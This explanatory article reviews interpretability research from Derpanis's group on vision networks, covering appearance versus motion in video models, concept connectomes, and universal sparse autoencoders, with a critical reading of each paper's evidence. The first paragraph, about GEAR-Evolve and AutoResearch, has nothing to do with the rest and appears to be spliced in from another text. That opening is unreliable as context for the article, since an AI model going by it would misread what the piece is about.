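The comparison used one run per method on one small task. The evidence that keeping a population helps is fairly convincing, since all three versions beat AutoResearch and kept improving after it stalled. The ranking among the three is less certain, because a lucky early discovery, such as the smaller batch size, could explain much of GEAR-Evolve's lead.

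## What have he and his students found inside vision networks?

The filters in Derpanis's doctoral work mostly measured motion, but a network trained on video might rely on appearance instead. Matthew Kowal studied this and related questions as Derpanis's student, first during a master's at Ryerson, co-supervised by Bruce, and then during a PhD at York (2020–2025, according to Kowal's CV).

### Three projects led by Kowal

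In the first project, Kowal, Siam and colleagues (2022) tested whether video networks rely on appearance or motion. Their paper, *Quantifying and Learning Static vs. Dynamic Information in Deep Spatiotemporal Networks*, became a journal article in 2024. They made pairs of videos that shared only motion or only appearance, by repainting a clip in two different styles or by shuffling its frames. Then they ran both clips through a network and measured how closely the activations of each channel (the output of one learned filter) matched across the pair. For example, a channel with a correlation of 0.8 on the shuffled pairs and 0.2 on the repainted pairs counts as static, because it responds to what single frames look like.

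Most of the networks favoured appearance. The exceptions had separate streams for appearance and motion, with connections between them. Diving48, a collection of diving videos that researchers had assumed tested motion, also favoured appearance. Appearance and motion can't be separated completely, because an object's outline is visible both in a single frame and in the way it moves.

In *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)*, Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis (2024) mapped how a network builds concepts out of simpler ones, layer by layer. For a class such as "tow truck", their program takes 50 images, divides them into regions with similar activations, and groups similar regions across images into concepts. To test whether two concepts are linked, the program calculates whether a small push towards one in an early layer would move the activations in a later layer towards the other. The strength of the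 link is the share of image regions for which it would.

In one network, the concepts "wheel" and "asphalt" fed into "wheel on the road". Networks typically used the most concepts per class, around 20, about a third of the way through their layers. At the end they used only about two, usually the object and its background. The maps can also help explain mistakes. When a network labelled a tricycle as a rickshaw, the map showed that the wheel and handlebars matched its tricycle concepts, but the collapsible hood and the background matched its rickshaw concepts.

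The third project came from Kowal's internship at the Toyota Research Institute. In *Understanding Video Transformers via Universal Concept Discovery*, Kowal, Dave and colleagues (2024) searched for concepts shared by four video transformers, which are networks that relate every part of a clip to every other part. One tracked hidden objects, one classified actions, one had learned from video without labels, and one had learned to match videos with text. The researchers grouped activations into regions that extend over space and time, then looked for concepts that covered the same regions in all four networks.

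They found 40 such sets of four. The early layers mostly encoded position, the middle layers followed individual objects, and some later layers captured events such as an object falling into a container. The average overlap within a set was 17 percent, compared with 0.6 percent for all possible combinations, but this gap is largely because the researchers kept only sets with an overlap above 15 percent. Better evidence is that the object concepts, with some help from an existing segmentation program, could outline moving objects in new videos fairly well.

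### How a sparse autoencoder works

The 2024 method found concepts in each network separately and then searched for matches, which becomes very slow as the number of networks grows. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method that learns the shared concepts directly. Harrish Thasarathan had been Derpanis's master's student at York and was still there on a graduate scholarship, presumably for a doctorate. Julian Forsyth lists only York as an affiliation. The other authors were Thomas Fel of Harvard's Kempner Institute, Kowal and Derpanis.

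In 2025 Kowal joined FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, to study how language models persuade people. FAR.AI's profile now describes that job in the past tense, and the latest version of the 2025 paper lists Goodfire AI, an interpretability company, among Kowal's affiliations.

Their method extends the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which works on one network at a time. For each small patch of an image, a vision network computes several hundred activations. A single activation is hard to interpret because it often rises for several unrelated things. An SAE rewrites the whole set as a combination of a few entries from a much larger dictionary:

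z = TopK(W(a − b))

â = zD

Here a holds the activations, and W and b are learned weights. TopK keeps the K largest results and sets the rest to zero, which gives the code z. Each row of the dictionary D is a pattern of activations, and â is the reconstruction. Training adjusts W, b and D to bring â as close as possible to a.

Suppose there are only two activations and three dictionary entries: fur (1, 0), curve (0, 1) and dog's face (0.6, 0.8). The activations (1.2, 1.6) could be 1.2 × fur + 1.6 × curve, or 2 × dog's face. If K is 1, only the second description is possible. Researchers name each entry by looking at the patches where it is strongest and judging what those patches have in common.

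### One set of concepts for three networks

Three separately trained SAEs would have unrelated dictionaries, in which entry 12 might mean fur for one network and sky for another. In a universal sparse autoencoder (USAE), each network has its own encoder and dictionary, but they all use the same code. Training repeats these steps:

1. Pick one network at random.
2. Encode its activations for a batch of images.
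3. Decode the result with every network's dictionary, to predict what each network computed for those images.
4. Add up the errors.
5. Update the chosen network's encoder and dictionary.

The loss is

L = Σⱼ ‖A⁽ʲ⁾ − Z D⁽ʲ⁾‖, with Z = Ψ⁽ⁱ⁾(A⁽ⁱ⁾)

where i is the chosen network, Ψ⁽ⁱ⁾ is its encoder, A⁽ʲ⁾ holds the activations of network j and D⁽ʲ⁾ is that network's dictionary. If the chosen encoder uses entry 12 for fur, the total error stays low only if entry 12 also stands for fur in the other dictionaries. The double bars normally mean the square root of the summed squared errors, but the appendix explains that Thasarathan and colleagues used absolute errors in practice because training went better and the concepts were easier to interpret. Picking one network at a time was a compromise. Encoding all of them at every step would take too much memory, and training on one random pair at a time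 was slow.

They used the final layers of three well-known networks: ViT, trained to label photographs; SigLIP, trained to match images with text; and DinoV2, trained to produce consistent activations for different crops of the same image and to fill in hidden patches. The dictionary had 6,144 entries, eight times the largest number of activations per patch. Training it on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, took about three days on one GPU.

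Many of the resulting concepts are easy to recognise, such as the colour yellow, thin wiry objects, bolts, and dogs' faces without the eyes. Some also worked on other kinds of pictures. For example, a concept for animals' lower jaws responded to human jaws in a collection of celebrity photographs.

### How much the networks share

A basic test is whether the code from one network can reconstruct another network's activations. The measure is R², which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always guessing the average. When it reconstructed each network's activations from that network's own code, the USAE scored 0.77 for DinoV2, 0.61 for SigLIP and 0.59 for ViT. Separate SAEs scored about 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7, so sharing a code makes reconstruction somewhat less accurate.

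Every score across networks was above zero, so the networks share something. In *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, Zhu and Luo (2026) later reported an average cross-network score of 0.20 for the same three networks, compared with 0.61 for a network's own code. Another network's code therefore captures about a third as much of the variation.

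Thasarathan and colleagues also counted how often each concept "fires", meaning that its value in the code exceeds a threshold. If p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the shares of its firings that come from each network, its firing entropy is

FE = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + p₃ log p₃) / log 3

If the concept fires equally often in all three, each share is 1/3 and the result is log 3 / log 3 = 1. If it fires equally often in two and never in the third, the result is log 2 / log 3, or about 0.63. If it fires in only one, the result is 0.

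More than 1,000 concepts, about a sixth of the dictionary, scored at or near 1. A second group clustered around 0.6, which the researchers interpret as concepts that favour two of the networks. That is plausible, but some of this group may belong mainly to one network, since a concept with 80 percent of its firings in one network and 10 percent in each of the others would score 0.58.

A concept could fire equally often in all three networks but never on the same patch, so the researchers also counted co-fires, where a concept fires in all three on the same patch. For roughly the 100 most important concepts, between 50 and 80 percent of firings were co-fires. This is probably not due to chance. If the networks fired independently, a concept would have to fire on about 71 percent of all patches in each network for even 50 percent of its firings to be co-fires, and few concepts in a sparse code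 are that active. The averages were much lower, at 27 percent for DinoV2, 33 for ViT and 34 for SigLIP. The networks therefore appear to share a core of concepts, but it is a small part of the dictionary.

### Are the shared concepts the important ones?

Thasarathan and colleagues conclude that the most important concepts are also highly universal. The number of co-fires had a correlation of 0.63 with importance, and 0.89 among concepts with more than 1,000 co-fires. They measured a concept's importance by its contribution to the reconstruction:

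importance = ‖(average value of the concept) × (its dictionary entry)‖²

Frequent firing inflates both numbers. For example, two concepts might be equally strong when they fire, and half of each one's firings might be co-fires, but one fires on 1,000 patches and the other on 10,000. The second has ten times as many co-fires and an average value ten times as high, so its importance is a hundred times as high, even though neither concept is more universal than the other.

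So the 0.89 is weak evidence for the conclusion. The share of co-fires declines from the most important concepts to the less important ones, which is better evidence because a share doesn't automatically grow with the total. A direct test would compare concepts that fire equally often. Measuring importance by a concept's effect on the network's answers would also help, because a concept can matter a lot for reconstruction but little for deciding whether a picture shows a dog.

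### Did joint training find new concepts?

The researchers also compared the USAE's dictionaries with those of separately trained SAEs. They paired the entries and counted a match when the cosine similarity was above 0.5, on a scale where 1 means two patterns point the same way and 0 means they are unrelated. For SigLIP, 23 percent of the concepts matched, compared with 26 percent for DinoV2 and 38 percent for ViT. The researchers suggest that joint training finds concepts that may not emerge when an SAE is trained on only one network.

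But two ordinary SAEs trained on the same network can also differ. Fel and Kowal had worked on this problem in *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025), which describes SAEs as "highly unstable" and proposes a more stable version. The joint-training paper lacks a control that compares two separate SAEs for the same network. If those matched on only 40 percent of their concepts, the 38 percent for ViT would be almost as high as it could be, and there would be little reason to think that joint training had found anything new. The paper and its appendix compare the results only with random vectors, which produced no matches. That comparison shows that the overlap is real but doesn't explain why it is so low.

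The 1,000 concepts with the most co-fires matched the separate dictionaries better, with an average similarity of 0.65 for DinoV2, 0.52 for ViT and 0.40 for SigLIP. The researchers would expect this if joint training favours concepts that every network has learned, but it would also happen if strong, common concepts reappear in almost every training run and rare ones don't.

Thasarathan and colleagues hope for a "canonical basis", a standard set of concepts for describing networks. But in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues dispute that SAEs can supply a unique and complete list of basic units. Their work concerns language models, but the USAE relies on the same kind of dictionary.

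### What only one network represents

Concepts with low firing entropy show where the networks differ. Several that fired only in DinoV2 involved perspective and 3D shape: lines converging on a vanishing point, scenes tilted left or right, uphill slopes, and the top faces of boxes. Thasarathan and colleagues attribute this to DinoV2's training, which rewards consistency between different views of an image. Some SigLIP concepts combined pictures with writing. One responded to both star shapes and the word "star", as might be expected from a network trained on images and text. These are selected examples, so they don't show how common such concepts are.

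Even the shared concepts varied between networks. For each network, the researchers generated an image that activated a chosen concept as strongly as possible. DinoV2's image for "curves" had larger curves than the other two networks' images. For "brown grass", some networks' images included birds, which suggests that those networks partly associate the grass with animals.

### Later methods

Two later groups built on the USAE and criticised it. Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini (2025), in *SPARC*, object that nothing forces the networks to use the same entries for the same image. Their method sums the outputs of all the encoders before choosing the largest, so every network has to use the same entries.

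They tested it on a version of DINO and on the image and text halves of CLIP, a network that matches pictures with captions. For each concept, they collected the 50 examples that activated it most in each network and compared the labels. A score of 1 means the labels were identical.

| Method | Networks must use the same entries | Trained to reconstruct other networks | Label similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
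| USAE | No | Yes | 0.22 |
| SPARC variant | No | Yes | 0.26 |
| SPARC variant | Yes | No | 0.73 |
| Full SPARC | Yes | Yes | 0.80 |

Most of the gain comes from the rule about using the same entries. Part of that gain is automatic, because the rule lets a concept fire in one network only on images where the combined outputs selected it, so the networks' top examples necessarily overlap more. The USAE may also have been badly suited to this test. It reconstructed DINO's activations with an R² of 0.11, far below the 0.77 that Thasarathan and colleagues reported for DinoV2, and they had warned that the method needs careful tuning as the number of networks grows. Still, the test showed a real weakness in the USAE, since only 45 percent of its concepts were active in all three networks.

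Zhu and Luo make a different criticism, that a USAE numbers its dictionary entries the same way for every network but still gives each network its own version of each entry. They instead use one dictionary shared by all the networks, plus a private one for each network's peculiarities. The shared dictionary alone reached an R² of about 0.54, which they compare with the USAE's 0.20. The comparison is uneven because their method starts from the activations of the network it is reconstructing, while the USAE had to start from another network's. More convincingly, the shared dictionary also reached about 0.5 on CLIP, which wasn't part of its original training, after they trained a simple adapter and a private dictionary for CLIP.

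### Reasons for the work

Derpanis and his co-authors give both practical and scientific reasons for this research. Thasarathan and colleagues argue that managing risk becomes impossible if researchers have to analyse every network in isolation, and that a shared set of concepts could make risk easier to manage. They also hope to help developers comply with regulation and design better networks. The 2024 video paper gives similar reasons. These are joint statements, so they don't show how much weight Derpanis gives each reason.

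The most detailed discussion is in the appendix to the Visual Concept Connectome paper, which Derpanis wrote with Kowal and Wildes. They note that some jurisdictions are moving towards laws that could restrict certain uses of AI or require systems to be interpretable, and they suggest that their maps might one day help provide explanations with legal standing. The maps could also show how a bias builds up from layer to layer in a network, which might help developers remove it. But they warn that explanations can give users "a false sense of security" and lead them to deploy systems that do more harm than good. Different methods can also give conflicting explanations of the same network, and the three researchers consider how to settle these conflicts an open question.
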